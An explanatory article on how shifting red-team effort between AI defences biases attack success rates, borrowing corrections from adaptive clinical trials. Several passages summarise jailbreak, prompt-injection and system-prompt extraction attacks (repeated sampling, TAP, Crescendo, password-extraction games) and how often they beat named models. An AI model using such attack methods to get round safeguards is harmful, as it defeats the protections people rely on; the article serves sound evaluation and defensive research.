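# Adaptive allocation of red-team effort: its effect on claimed robustness gains, and which clinical-trial corrections apply

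## Red-team comparisons and adaptive clinical trials

Red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out where it fails. Much of it is exploratory, with testers looking for bad behaviour and reporting what they find. Developers and researchers also use it to produce numbers, mainly the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks that succeed. They compare those numbers to argue that one safeguard resists attack better than another. Testers who run such a comparison often shift their remaining effort partway through, based on what has worked so far. This can change the result even if they record every attack honestly.

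Some clinical trials use a similar practice, assigning more new patients to the treatment that has done best so far. Medical statisticians have argued about this since 1933, and a large literature covers how it affects a trial's conclusions and how to correct for it. The more closely red-teaming resembles these trials, the more of that literature a red team can use.

### A comparison of two defences

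A defence is any model, filter or safeguard whose resistance to attack someone wants to measure. Suppose a developer wants to compare defence A, its current filter and the baseline, with defence B, the proposed replacement. The red team has a budget of 200 attempts, each of which is one attack sent to one defence. After each attempt, a judge (a person, a simple text-matching program or another AI model) records a break if the attack succeeded and a block if it failed. The team splits its budget evenly and records 40 breaks in 100 attempts on A and 25 in 100 on B. The developer then reports that the new filter cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 40% to 25%, a robustness gain of 15 percentage points. Equivalently, the block rate rises from 60% to 75%.

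These invented figures count attempts, unlike many published ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an ASR usually gives the share of attack goals achieved, where a goal might be one particular harmful request. A goal that testers attack fifty times may count as achieved after a single successful attempt, so the two kinds of rate can differ widely.

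Chouldechova and colleagues also separate two things the developer might mean. One is that B had fewer breaks than A in these 200 attempts, which is a description, and the other is that B is harder to break, which is an inference about attacks nobody has yet sent. The estimand is the quantity the developer wants to know, here the difference between the two defences' true block rates under a stated kind of attack. The observed 15-point difference is only an estimate of it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the trial's participants, and applying them to other patients requires further argument.

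Part of that argument is a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the two defences have the same true block rate. If both blocked 67.5% of attempts, the average of the two observed rates, a gap of at least 15 points in either direction would occur by chance in about 3% of such tests. Statisticians usually declare a difference when this probability is below 5%. Declaring a difference when there is none is a type I error, or false positive, and the threshold is meant to limit its rate to 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. With true block rates of 60% and 75%, 100 attempts on each defence give a power of a little over 60%, and the team would need roughly 150 on each to reach the customary 80%.

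All of this arithmetic assumes that the team fixed the even split in advance.

### Trials that respond to their own results

In response-adaptive randomisation (RAR), a new patient's chance of receiving a given treatment depends on how earlier patients fared. William Thompson proposed it in 1933, and Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the fullest recent review, think it was probably the first adaptive trial design. Thompson restated the idea in *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935). He preferred to shift gradually between two treatments, using each in proportion to the probability that it is the better one, whereas ordinary practice made no distinction between them up to a certain point and then rejected one entirely.

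If P is the probability that the first treatment is better, then under Thompson's rule the chance of wrongly giving the next patient the first treatment is P(1 − P), and the chance of wrongly giving the second is the same. Thompson chose the rule because it makes these two risks equal. A doctor who always picked the current leader would be less likely to give the next patient the worse treatment, but would learn nothing more about the other treatment.

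The method is now called Thompson sampling. With defences in place of treatments and blocked attacks in place of recoveries, it works as follows.

1. Before the first attempt, treat every block rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, for each defence separately.
2. From the results so far, work out the probability P that B's true block rate is higher than A's.
3. Send the next attempt to B with probability P and to A with probability 1 − P.
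4. Add the judge's verdict to the tally of the defence attacked, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

For step 2, a defence with s blocks and r breaks gets a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and r + 1, which shows how plausible each block rate is given those results. P is the probability that a draw from B's distribution exceeds a draw from A's. A program can make one draw from each and attack the defence with the higher value, so it attacks B with probability P.

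P starts at 1/2 and can change quickly. If the first attempt goes to B and B blocks it, P rises to 2/3. If the second goes to A and breaks it, P rises to 5/6, so the next attempt has a one in six chance of going to A. Thompson got such probabilities without a computer, by shuffling ball bearings in the lid of a cardboard box. In four trial runs of 40 imaginary patients each, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time, this method assigned only 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients to the treatment that always failed. Many later designs make the odds change less sharply. In a common version by Thall and Wathen, the tester takes the square roots of P and 1 − P and rescales them to add up to one, which would lower the 5/6 above (83%) to 69%.

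Clinical trials adopted adaptive allocation to benefit the patients in them. Berry (2025), a statistician who has designed many such trials, makes this case most strongly in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*. Berry argues that a patient inside a trial matters as much as one who falls ill after it, and that investigators who blind themselves to the accumulating results to avoid an ethical problem are behaving unethically. A small calculation supports the claim that adapting helps. With four patients, two treatments and no prior knowledge of either, any plan that ignores the results cures half the patients on average, while the best adaptive plan cures 5/9 of them. With 100 patients, the best adaptive plan cures 65%, and it can never exceed two thirds however many patients there are.

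### From play-the-winner to I-SPY 2

A simpler family of rules developed alongside Thompson's. Herbert Robbins in 1952 and Marvin Zelen in 1969 proposed playing the winner, which means giving the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. After the first patient, the previous patient's treatment and outcome fully determine each assignment. In 1978 Wei and Durham made the rule random by using an urn. The investigator draws a ball to choose the treatment, returns it, and then adds a ball for that treatment if the patient does well or for the other treatment if the patient does badly.

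The first clinical study to use the urn did the field lasting harm. In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) tested ECMO, a modified heart-lung machine, on newborns whose lungs were failing and who, they believed, had at least an 80% chance of dying under conventional care. They felt obliged to randomise but were reluctant to withhold a possibly lifesaving treatment from half the infants. Their urn began with one ball for each treatment. The first infant received ECMO and survived, and the second received conventional care and died, which brought the odds to three to one in favour of ECMO. Every later infant was assigned ECMO and survived, so the study ended with eleven infants on ECMO and one on conventional care.

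This was not an unusual draw. Given the first two results, and with every ECMO infant surviving, the chance that the urn would never again pick conventional care before randomisation stopped at the tenth infant was 3 in 11. Bartlett and colleagues conceded that starting with two or three pairs of balls would have been better.

Critics said the study had shown a great deal about ECMO but almost nothing about the alternative. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that the one control infant was also the sickest in the study. Ware and a colleague had earlier objected more harshly that the design always selects a winner, so it would select the new therapy in half of all trials even if the two were equally good, a type I error rate of 50%. Berry replied, in a comment printed with Ware's article, that this rate averages over results that could have occurred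 but did not, and that the trial's data, together with past patients' records, already favoured ECMO. Much of the later dispute is about whether to judge a trial by how often its design would mislead or by the data it produced.

Ware's group ran a second trial in Boston. They randomised infants evenly between conventional care and ECMO until four had died on one treatment, then gave everyone the other. In the first phase, six of ten infants survived on conventional care and all nine survived on ECMO. In the second, 19 of 20 survived on ECMO. Conventional care did better than the two hospitals' earlier records suggested, in which 11 of 13 comparable infants had died, although with numbers this small the difference may be chance. A control group known mainly from old records is a weak basis for comparison, as is a baseline defence whose block rate comes from last year's test. The question remained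 open, and British investigators later ran the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996).

According to Robertson and colleagues, the controversy kept RAR out of most trials for about twenty years, until it returned through cancer research. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, tests several drugs at once and adjusts the randomisation according to the probability that each drug works for patients with a given biological profile. Drugs that do well "graduate" from the trial, others drop out, and new ones replace them. Robertson and colleagues say that adding and removing drugs in this way is arguably the trial's main feature, so its success is only partial evidence for RAR.

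### The dispute

Opinion on response-adaptive randomization is still divided. Robertson and colleagues quote two criticisms from 2020. The biostatistician Peter Thall advised anyone offered the method to "Just Say No", and Michael Proschan and Scott Evans wrote that it "causes numerous problems that more than offset any potential benefits". Critics say that it reduces statistical power, gives biased estimates when conditions change during the trial, and can assign more patients to the worse treatment. Thall and colleagues found that, in some settings, Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one, in trials of at most 200 patients.

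Defenders of adaptive allocation reply that the critics keep testing one kind of rule. Robertson and colleagues simulated 200-patient trials with true success rates of 25% and 35%. Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one in about 14% of trials, compared with 7% for tossing a fair coin for each patient and 1% for the urn. In *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) publish a reply to an influential 2011 critique; the reply had missed a journal's deadline for letters. For success rates of 20% and 35%, a rule that tilts the allocation only mildly reached 80% power with 210 patients, compared with 219 for an even split, and resulted in about nine fewer treatment failures.

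Both sides have a point, and their numbers are compatible. The rules that shift allocation most strongly help patients most but also cause the most problems, while milder rules are safer and help less. In the simulation by Robertson and colleagues, an average of 65 of 200 patients were cured under Thompson sampling, compared with 61 under the urn rule and 60 under coin-flip allocation.

### Where the comparison with trials holds

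| Clinical trial | Red-team test | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Arm (a treatment) | Defence | Close, if nobody changes the defence during the test |
| Patient | Attempt | Loose: one attack can go to several defences, while a patient usually gets one treatment |
| Response (recovery, survival) | Block | Fair, but a block depends on the judge |
| Allocation rule | Attack plan | Loose: a plan may involve no randomisation and no written rule |
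| Control arm | Baseline defence | Close, if the baseline keeps receiving attempts |

A judge may misread one defence's answers more often than another's, whereas survival in a clinical trial needs no interpretation. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. Corrections for adaptive allocation don't remove this error.

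A larger difference is the motive for adapting. Trial designers accept the statistical drawbacks of RAR because it benefits patients, though even that justification is contested. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, calls it a partial response because some patients still receive the treatment that looks worse. A red team has no patients to protect, so five more blocks in 200 attempts help nobody. Testers looking for flaws may prefer to focus on whichever defence breaks more easily, while a trial would favour the treatment that works better.

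Precision gives little reason to adapt either, at least in the running case. The split that most precisely estimates the gap between block rates of 60% and 75% is about 106 attempts on A and 94 on B, and it reduces the variance by less than half of one per cent compared with an even split. Even in medicine, where adaptation has a benefit to weigh against its drawbacks, a 2025 guide, *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, suggests that fixed or tightly restricted allocation may be preferable when there are only two arms. The case for an even split is even stronger for a red team whose sole aim is to compare two defences. Adaptive plans make sense when the team also wants to find as many breaks as it can, although they weaken the comparison.

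Attackers also improve during a test, because a tester or an automated attacker uses each result to refine the next attempt. Patients in a trial don't learn from earlier results in this way, but trials have a milder version of the problem. Ware warned that any scheme in which assignment depends on accumulating data can bias the comparison if the patient population changes over time. A similar change is likely in a red-team test, because the attackers are trying to improve. If most of the late attempts go to B, B faces a more practised attacker than A did, and part of the measured difference between them comes from the timing of the attacks.

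## Where red teams send their attacks, and what the results measure

The comparison with clinical trials matters only if red teams move effort between defences. They do, though seldom by a written rule. In public competitions, players choose which model to attack next, and prizes influence their choice. Some laboratory tests attack each defence until it breaks, so the strongest defences receive the most attacks. Most research on "adaptive red teaming", however, is about how to get more breaks out of a single target.

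### Three kinds of adaptation

An attacker can adapt the prompt, the style of attack or which defence to attack. Most automated attackers adapt the prompt by sending one, reading the reply and revising it. Others keep a list of attack styles and shift towards those that have worked. *Red-Bandit* (2025) does this with a multi-armed bandit, a method that divides attempts among options with unknown rewards. Thompson sampling is one such method. In Red-Bandit the options are attack styles, and every attack goes to the same target. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a bandit to choose the instructions that an attacking model receives, and rewards variety as well as success.

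The method closest to a response-adaptive trial is Microsoft's *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which uses Thompson sampling to choose among categories of risk. It first covers every category, then tests more in those where the target has failed. The researchers warn that the failure rates do not estimate how often the target would fail in use, because the program deliberately concentrates on weaknesses.

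A red team can adapt its prompts or styles and still compare two defences fairly if it runs the same program against each, from a fresh start and with the same budget. The adaptation is then part of the attack, and the results measure how well each defence withstands that program. If the team moves effort between defences in response to earlier results, those results also determine how thoroughly it tests each one.

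No published study appears to have measured how often this kind of reallocation leads a team to declare a difference that does not exist. In closely related work, Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two attack success rates are comparable, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test can supply. Neither paper examines effort that moves between defences.

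Researchers usually judge allocation rules by the failures the rules find. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compares several rules for dividing a test budget between scenarios, with 30 repeated runs at budgets from 50 to 700. One of its metrics is the share of the budget that a rule spends on scenarios with no recorded failures, and a lower share is better. In a comparison of defences, however, unsuccessful attacks are the evidence that a defence is strong.

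### Which defences receive the most attacks

A red team can send more attempts to the defence that looks weakest, to find more breaks, or to the one that looks strongest, to test whether it holds up. A clinical trial that assigns more patients to the leading treatment is doing the equivalent of the second.

In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, players attacked the weakest model more often than the strongest. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 players on 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names and made the default choice of model effectively random, but players could switch at any time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, received 19,600 attempts, of which 8.5% succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, received 12,000, of which 0.5% succeeded.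 The totals do not show why players attacked Gemini more often, but an obvious possible reason is that it was easier to break.

Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the uneven effort but argue that the ranking holds despite it. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different players, and attacks did not clearly succeed more often against models with more attackers. This is weak evidence, because the 50 most active players accounted for about 88% of the activity. A better argument is that successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so a few thousand more attempts would probably not have changed its attack success rate much.

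They also replayed a set of 2,679 successful attacks against the models, leaving out the screen-based ones for models that cannot read images. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the strongest, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the weakest, with 45% succeeding, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. This was despite the set containing more attacks collected from Gemini than from any other model, which should have raised its rate. The competition's ranking therefore looks reliable at the top but not at the bottom.

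Prizes can draw effort towards both easy and resistant targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition, in which almost 2,000 players made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded total breaks, speed and first breaks. Rewarding total breaks gives players a reason to stay with whatever breaks easily, and rewarding first breaks draws them to models that have held out. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after players had had weeks to practise, and the organisers warn that its late entry may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it.

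*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition, covering ten models and five defences, that awarded $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. A rival could take the prize with a shorter prompt, so players had reason to return to challenges they already knew how to beat. A bug bounty that pays for each reported break creates a similar incentive. If the bounty records only successful attacks, nobody can calculate a success rate from its records.

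The rules of a game can also determine which defence players attack. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports on an online game in which players try to extract a password from a guarded model and must succeed before they can advance. More than a million people have played it. Players leave a defence once they break it and stay on one that holds. Those at later levels are probably more skilled, because they have beaten the earlier ones. The designers randomise the order of some levels, which makes those levels easier to compare.

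The clearest case of probing defences that survive earlier attacks is *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, a company that sells verification tools, tried to make a model reveal secrets held in its instructions. They first sent 250 attacks to each defence, then attacked seven defences in rounds of ten until each had a near-complete leak or reached 500 rounds. Five broke, at rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. The other two, which both filtered the model's output, went through the full 500 rounds three times without a leak.

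In the long test, a defence that broke at round 39 had received about 390 attacks, while each survivor received 15,000 over its three runs. (The paper gives 15,000 as the total for both survivors, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.) This imbalance cannot explain the filters' lead, since they held out against far more attacks than the other defences. The team would have learned much less from a short test with the same number of attacks on each defence, because after 250 attacks none of the five defences that later broke had suffered a near-complete leak, though all had begun to leak something.

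Organisers seldom seem to tell testers how to divide their effort. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods and lists thirteen ways in which instructions vary. The list includes incentives and resource limits, which range from thirty minutes to two weeks, but not the division of effort between targets. An even division is easy when a program runs the attacks, as in the paper's own experiment, where each of five target models received exactly 4,500 attacks.

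### What the numbers count

Whether an uneven split matters depends on the measure. Suppose each attempt on a defence has the same chance p of a break, independently of the others. There are three common ways to report the result:

- Success per attempt is the number of breaks divided by the number of attempts, which estimates p.
- At least one break in N attempts has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with N.
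- Attempts to first break averages 1/p, if the attacker continues until something works.

Suppose two identical defences each have a 1% chance of breaking per attempt, and a team sends 300 attempts to the first and 50 to the second. The team has a 95% chance of breaking the first at least once and a 40% chance of breaking the second. In 58% of such tests it breaks only the first, and could report a difference that does not exist. It breaks only the second in 2% of tests.

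A team that concentrates on the strongest-looking defence therefore understates that defence's advantage on this measure and makes the defences it neglects look better than they are. With a split of 300 to 50, the heavily attacked defence would have to be six times as hard to break to score the same as the other.

The same arithmetic applies when the gain is real. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking baseline A and a 0.5% chance of breaking new defence B, and the team divides 350 attempts between them. In the last column of the table, a search that finds nothing is counted as having used the whole budget for that defence.

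| Split of attempts | Chance of at least one break | Average attempts used |
|---|---|---|
| 175 on each | A 82.8%, B 58.4% | A 83, B 117 |
| 300 on A, 50 on B (chasing breaks) | A 95.1%, B 22.2% | A 95, B 44 |
| 50 on A, 300 on B (probing the survivor) | A 39.5%, B 77.8% | A 40, B 156 |

With an even split, B leads by 24 percentage points in the middle column. Chasing breaks raises that lead to 73 points, while probing the survivor puts B 38 points behind.

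The last column has the opposite error. B is the better defence, but it appears to fall faster than A when it receives only 50 attempts, because its count cannot exceed 50. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, the average number of calls to the target, capped at the budget. The measure works there because every target has the same maximum budget.

Success per attempt averages 1% for A and 0.5% for B under all three splits, as long as the team fixes the split beforehand. It becomes biased when the team uses results to choose the split, which the next section covers.

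The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, players could read a model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Kaur found a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, but the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the total number of harmful responses. The share of responses that were harmful could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

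### One try against 392

Published comparisons sometimes use a different one of these measures for each attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine an earlier study in which one attack method scored 89% against a model and a rival method scored 31%. For the 89% figure, the original researchers drew 392 responses to each harmful request, used a scoring model to choose the most promising one, and counted a success if that response met the goal. For the 31% figure, they judged a single response per request.

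If a single response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. The method with 392 tries could therefore have won without being any better on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. They suggest that a fairer test would have counted the rival method's best result from 392 of the 500 candidate attacks it had produced for each request.

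The average success rate of single attack tries is not enough to work out the success rate over many tries, or the reverse. Suppose two systems both fail on 20% of single tries. If one always fails on a fifth of the attack goals and never on the rest, fifty tries per goal still achieve only 20% of the goals. If the other has a 20% chance of failing on each try at every goal, fifty tries per goal achieve practically all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in a real model. Making its responses more random left single-try success at around 20%, except at the most extreme settings, but raised the success rate over 49 tries, because more of the goals went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

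Judging by the competition data, breaks can be very uneven across scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 324 attempts for each of its 37 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and players had spread their effort evenly, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 13, or 35%.

Repeating a request is also a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, and sampled 50 responses to each at a highly random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, a single try had succeeded for 31%, and the best of 17 specialised attack methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries.

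The two studies did not use identical judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. Some requests were also mild enough that a safe model could reasonably answer them, which makes the model look weaker than it is. The experiment still gives a sense of how much repetition can achieve without a clever attack.

With enough attempts, the measure no longer distinguishes between defences. In the competition with 22 models, players eventually produced every target behaviour on every model, although success rates per attempt still differed between models.

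### Rankings that change with the budget

A study by He and colleagues compared 11 attack methods under the same limit on calls to the target, counting each response as one call. With five calls per goal against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of goals and Best-of-N, a repeated-sampling method, on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%, but TAP needed fewer calls on average (16 against 27). Which method did better at the larger budget therefore depends on whether success rate or number of calls is measured.

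Their results also show that the ranking of defences can change with the attack, even at equal effort. With 100 calls per goal, Best-of-N succeeded on 54.5% of goals against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and on 71.0% and 92.0% against the company's two open-weight gpt-oss models, which makes GPT-4o look the most robust of the three. But TAP succeeded on 85.0% of goals against GPT-4o, and on only 22.5% and 58.0% against the gpt-oss models, which makes GPT-4o look the least robust. Anyone claiming a gain therefore has to specify the attack as well as the number of attempts.

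Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five attacks that unfold over a conversation. They ran each attack first with its original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target, then with at most 10 interactions, limited retries and no restarts. The smaller budget lowered the success rate of one attack, ActorBreaker, by 20 to 36 percentage points depending on the target, and changed that of another, Crescendo, by no more than 5. Against GPT-4o, Crescendo rose from fourth place to a tie for second, and a third attack, XTeaming, fell from second to fourth.

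Their figures also show how unequal budgets could affect a claimed gain. The table below treats GPT-4o as the baseline and GPT-5 as the improved defence, both facing CoA, the attack whose results changed most on GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues always gave the two models the same budget, so the last two rows recombine their results to show what a team with an uneven split would have seen.

| Maximum interactions | ASR by goal, CoA's own judge | GPT-5's gain | GPT-5's gain if three judges must agree |
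|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on both | GPT-4o 92.5%, GPT-5 81.1% | 11.4 points | 28.3 points |
| 10 on both | GPT-4o 80.5%, GPT-5 45.9% | 34.6 points | 33.4 points |
| 10 on GPT-4o, 50 on GPT-5 | GPT-4o 80.5%, GPT-5 81.1% | −0.6 points | 23.9 points |
| 50 on GPT-4o, 10 on GPT-5 | GPT-4o 92.5%, GPT-5 45.9% | 46.6 points | 37.8 points |

Under CoA's own judge, a red team would have measured a gain of anywhere from zero, if it had probed GPT-5 harder, to 47 points, if it had neglected GPT-5. The range is much narrower when three judges must agree, so part of the instability comes from the leniency of CoA's judge. The error is in the same direction in both columns.

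If a team keeps an ordered log of its attempts, it can partly correct this problem afterwards by comparing both defences at the smaller budget. In the invented example with 300 attempts on A and 50 on B, it would count only the first 50 attempts on A. This discards most of the data on A, and it helps only if the attackers were about equally practised during the attempts that are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that without such a log, a mismatch between measures is often impossible to correct.

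### What a clean sheet is worth

Developers often report that testers found no breaks. Kaur calculates how much this should change our belief about whether a model is safe. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptably safe one. Finding no harm in n independent trials multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))^n. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which a single result can shift those odds within a given budget.

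Suppose an attack procedure succeeds on 90% of unsafe models (q₁) and 10% of safe ones (q₀). One clean trial, in which the procedure fails, then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the procedure succeeds on 90% of both, a clean trial provides no evidence about whether the model is safe, however high the attack success rate. To estimate q₁, testers need a reference model that they know to be unsafe, and q₀ is even harder to estimate. Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports q₁.

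In the example with 300 and 50 attempts, suppose a team wants to know whether a defence breaks on 1% of attempts or on 0.5%. By the formula, seeing no breaks in 300 attempts divides the odds of the 1% rate by 4.5, while seeing none in 50 divides them by only 1.3. One break in 300 divides them by 2.3, so a defence that broke once in 300 attempts can have better evidence behind it than one that never broke in 50.

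Confidence limits lead to the same conclusion. With 95% confidence, no breaks in 50 attempts rules out only break rates above 5.8%, while one break in 300 attempts rules out rates above about 1.6%. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish such limits with every clean result.

These figures all assume that attempts are independent. Kaur argues that an adaptive campaign, in which each attempt builds on the last, is a single trial however many attempts it contains. A longer campaign can still be more informative because it is more likely to break an unsafe defence, but this increases q₁ and leaves n at one. To add trials, a team must start again with a new operator or random seed and carry nothing over from earlier campaigns.

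By that standard, Deep and colleagues ran three trials on each surviving filter, not 15,000. When three campaigns all fail, the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A fixed filter is more predictable than a model, which is a reason to expect a much lower figure, but that reason is based on the filter's design rather than the number of attacks.

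Their scoring method further weakens the clean result. The filter blocks any response that contains text from the protected instructions. The scorer searched for the secrets, the model's assigned name and long verbatim passages from the same instructions. The test therefore supports the claim that the filter stops verbatim leaks, but both the filter and the scorer could miss a secret disclosed in altered form. The measured rate of such leaks would stay near zero whether or not the filter was safe, and q₁ would almost equal q₀.

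## How favouring the leader distorts measured block rates

Adaptive reallocation can bias a measured block rate even if the attackers never improve and the judge never makes a mistake. To isolate this effect, suppose each defence blocks each attempt with a fixed probability. The leader is the defence with the higher block rate so far. Probing the survivor means favouring the leader, and chasing breaks means favouring the other defence.

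### A formula for the bias

Bowden and Trippa (2015) derive a short formula for the error in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*. For one defence, let p be the true block rate, N the number of attempts it receives and S the number it blocks, so the measured block rate is p̂ = S/N. N is partly random because the team reacts to results. E is the average over many repetitions of the whole test.

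1. Every attempt sent to the defence has the same chance p of ending in a block, whatever happened earlier. Expected blocks therefore equal expected attempts times the true rate, or E(S) = p × E(N).
2. Since S = N × p̂, it follows that E(N × p̂) = p × E(N).
3. The covariance of N and p̂ is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. By definition it equals E(N × p̂) − E(N) × E(p̂), which by step 2 is E(N) × (p − E(p̂)).
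4. Dividing by E(N) and changing the sign gives the bias:

E(p̂) − p = −Cov(N, p̂) / E(N)

If the team fixes N in advance, the covariance and the bias are both zero. If the team makes more attempts when the block rate is high, the covariance is positive and the measured rate is too low on average. If it makes fewer attempts when the block rate is high, the measured rate is too high on average.

Step 1 holds under adaptive allocation because the team picks each target before seeing the outcome. It fails if p changes during the test. The formula also requires at least one attempt on every defence, since a defence with no attempts has no block rate to average.

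Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that a wide class of allocation rules makes measured rates too low on average. With two options, this holds for every measured rate as long as the results influence the allocation and a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen next.

The formula also limits the bias to at most the standard deviation of p̂ multiplied by the relative spread of N (its standard deviation divided by its mean), because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition were independent, the standard deviation of its measured rate was about 0.06 percentage points, and the bias was probably smaller. This bias matters in small tests, and in large ones where some defence gets very few attempts.

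### A test with four attempts

Suppose two defences each block half of all attempts. The team attacks each once, then sends two more attempts to the leader, tossing a coin if they are tied. One defence ends up with three attempts and the other with one.

| First two results | Chance | Average block rate, defence with three attempts | Block rate, defence with one attempt | Average lead of the first over the second |
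|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block, one break | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Two blocks | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Two breaks | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average over all tests | | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The two defences are equally likely to get the three attempts, so the measured block rate of each averages halfway between 7/12 and 1/4, which is 5/12. Both defences therefore look 1/12, or about 8 percentage points, weaker than they are. The formula gives the same answer, since the covariance is 1/6 and the expected number of attempts is 2.

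The defence with more attempts leads by 1/3 on average, although the two are identical. The early leader would still finish ahead by 1/4 on average if the team gave each defence one of the last two attempts, because the early leader has usually been lucky.

The difference comes from the first attempt. The defence that goes on to receive the extra attempts blocked its first one 3/4 of the time, and the other defence blocked its first one only 1/4 of the time. Two more attempts at the true rate of 1/2 bring the leader's average down to 7/12. The trailing defence is not attacked again, so its average stays at 1/4. An even split would have brought the two averages to 5/8 and 3/8. Favouring the leader therefore makes the leader's measured rate more accurate and the trailing defence's much less accurate.

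Nie and colleagues work out a version with three attempts, in which the third goes to the leader and ties always go to the first option. At true rates of 1/2, each measured rate is too low by 1/16 on average. The bias grows if the team sends the leader more attempts. In the coin-toss version, it approaches 1/8 as the number of extra attempts rises without limit, giving an average measured rate of 3/8, because the trailing defence still has only its one attempt.

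The same thing happens in a test of more realistic size. Suppose both filters in the running example block 67.5% of attempts, and the team sends 50 attempts to each and then 100 more to the leader. Each filter's measured rate averages about 66.3%, 1.2 points too low. The early leader finishes about 5.0 points ahead on average, compared with 3.7 if the team splits the last 100 attempts evenly.

### Chasing breaks

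If the team sends the last two attempts to the defence that looks weaker, the same calculation applies with blocks and breaks exchanged. Each measured block rate now averages 7/12, so both defences look stronger than they are. An early leader keeps its lucky score because the team then attacks only the other defence. The less-attacked defence leads by 1/3 on average, the same exaggeration as before.

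Some clinical trials produce this error even though the split between treatments stays fixed. Bowden and Trippa describe a design in which investigators give each of two treatments to 100 patients, then compare the results. If the difference is promising but not yet convincing, they recruit more patients, and the weaker it looks, the more they recruit. When the early difference is large by chance, they add few patients, so the later data do little to correct it. The final estimate of the difference is therefore too large on average.

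In the Gray Swan competition, directing more attempts at models that had already broken would have slightly raised every model's measured block rate, but the bias is negligible with so many attempts. It is a greater concern for a team that makes only a few dozen attempts per defence and tends to move on from defences that hold.

### Stopping early and picking the winner

Choosing when to stop and which defence to report can also bias a measured block rate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, distinguish these choices from that of where to send each attempt. They show that favouring the leader lowers the measured rate on average, while stopping on a success or choosing the best-looking option afterwards raises it.

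One of their examples fits red teaming well. A team attacks a defence until the first break, then reports one break divided by the number of attempts. If the true ASR per attempt is p, the reported rate averages p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p). For a defence that breaks on 1% of attempts, the average reported rate is 4.7%. A few lucky early breaks produce very high rates, and long searches cannot produce rates low enough to balance them. The number of attempts to the first break still averages 100, which is correct, so a team that works this way should report that count.

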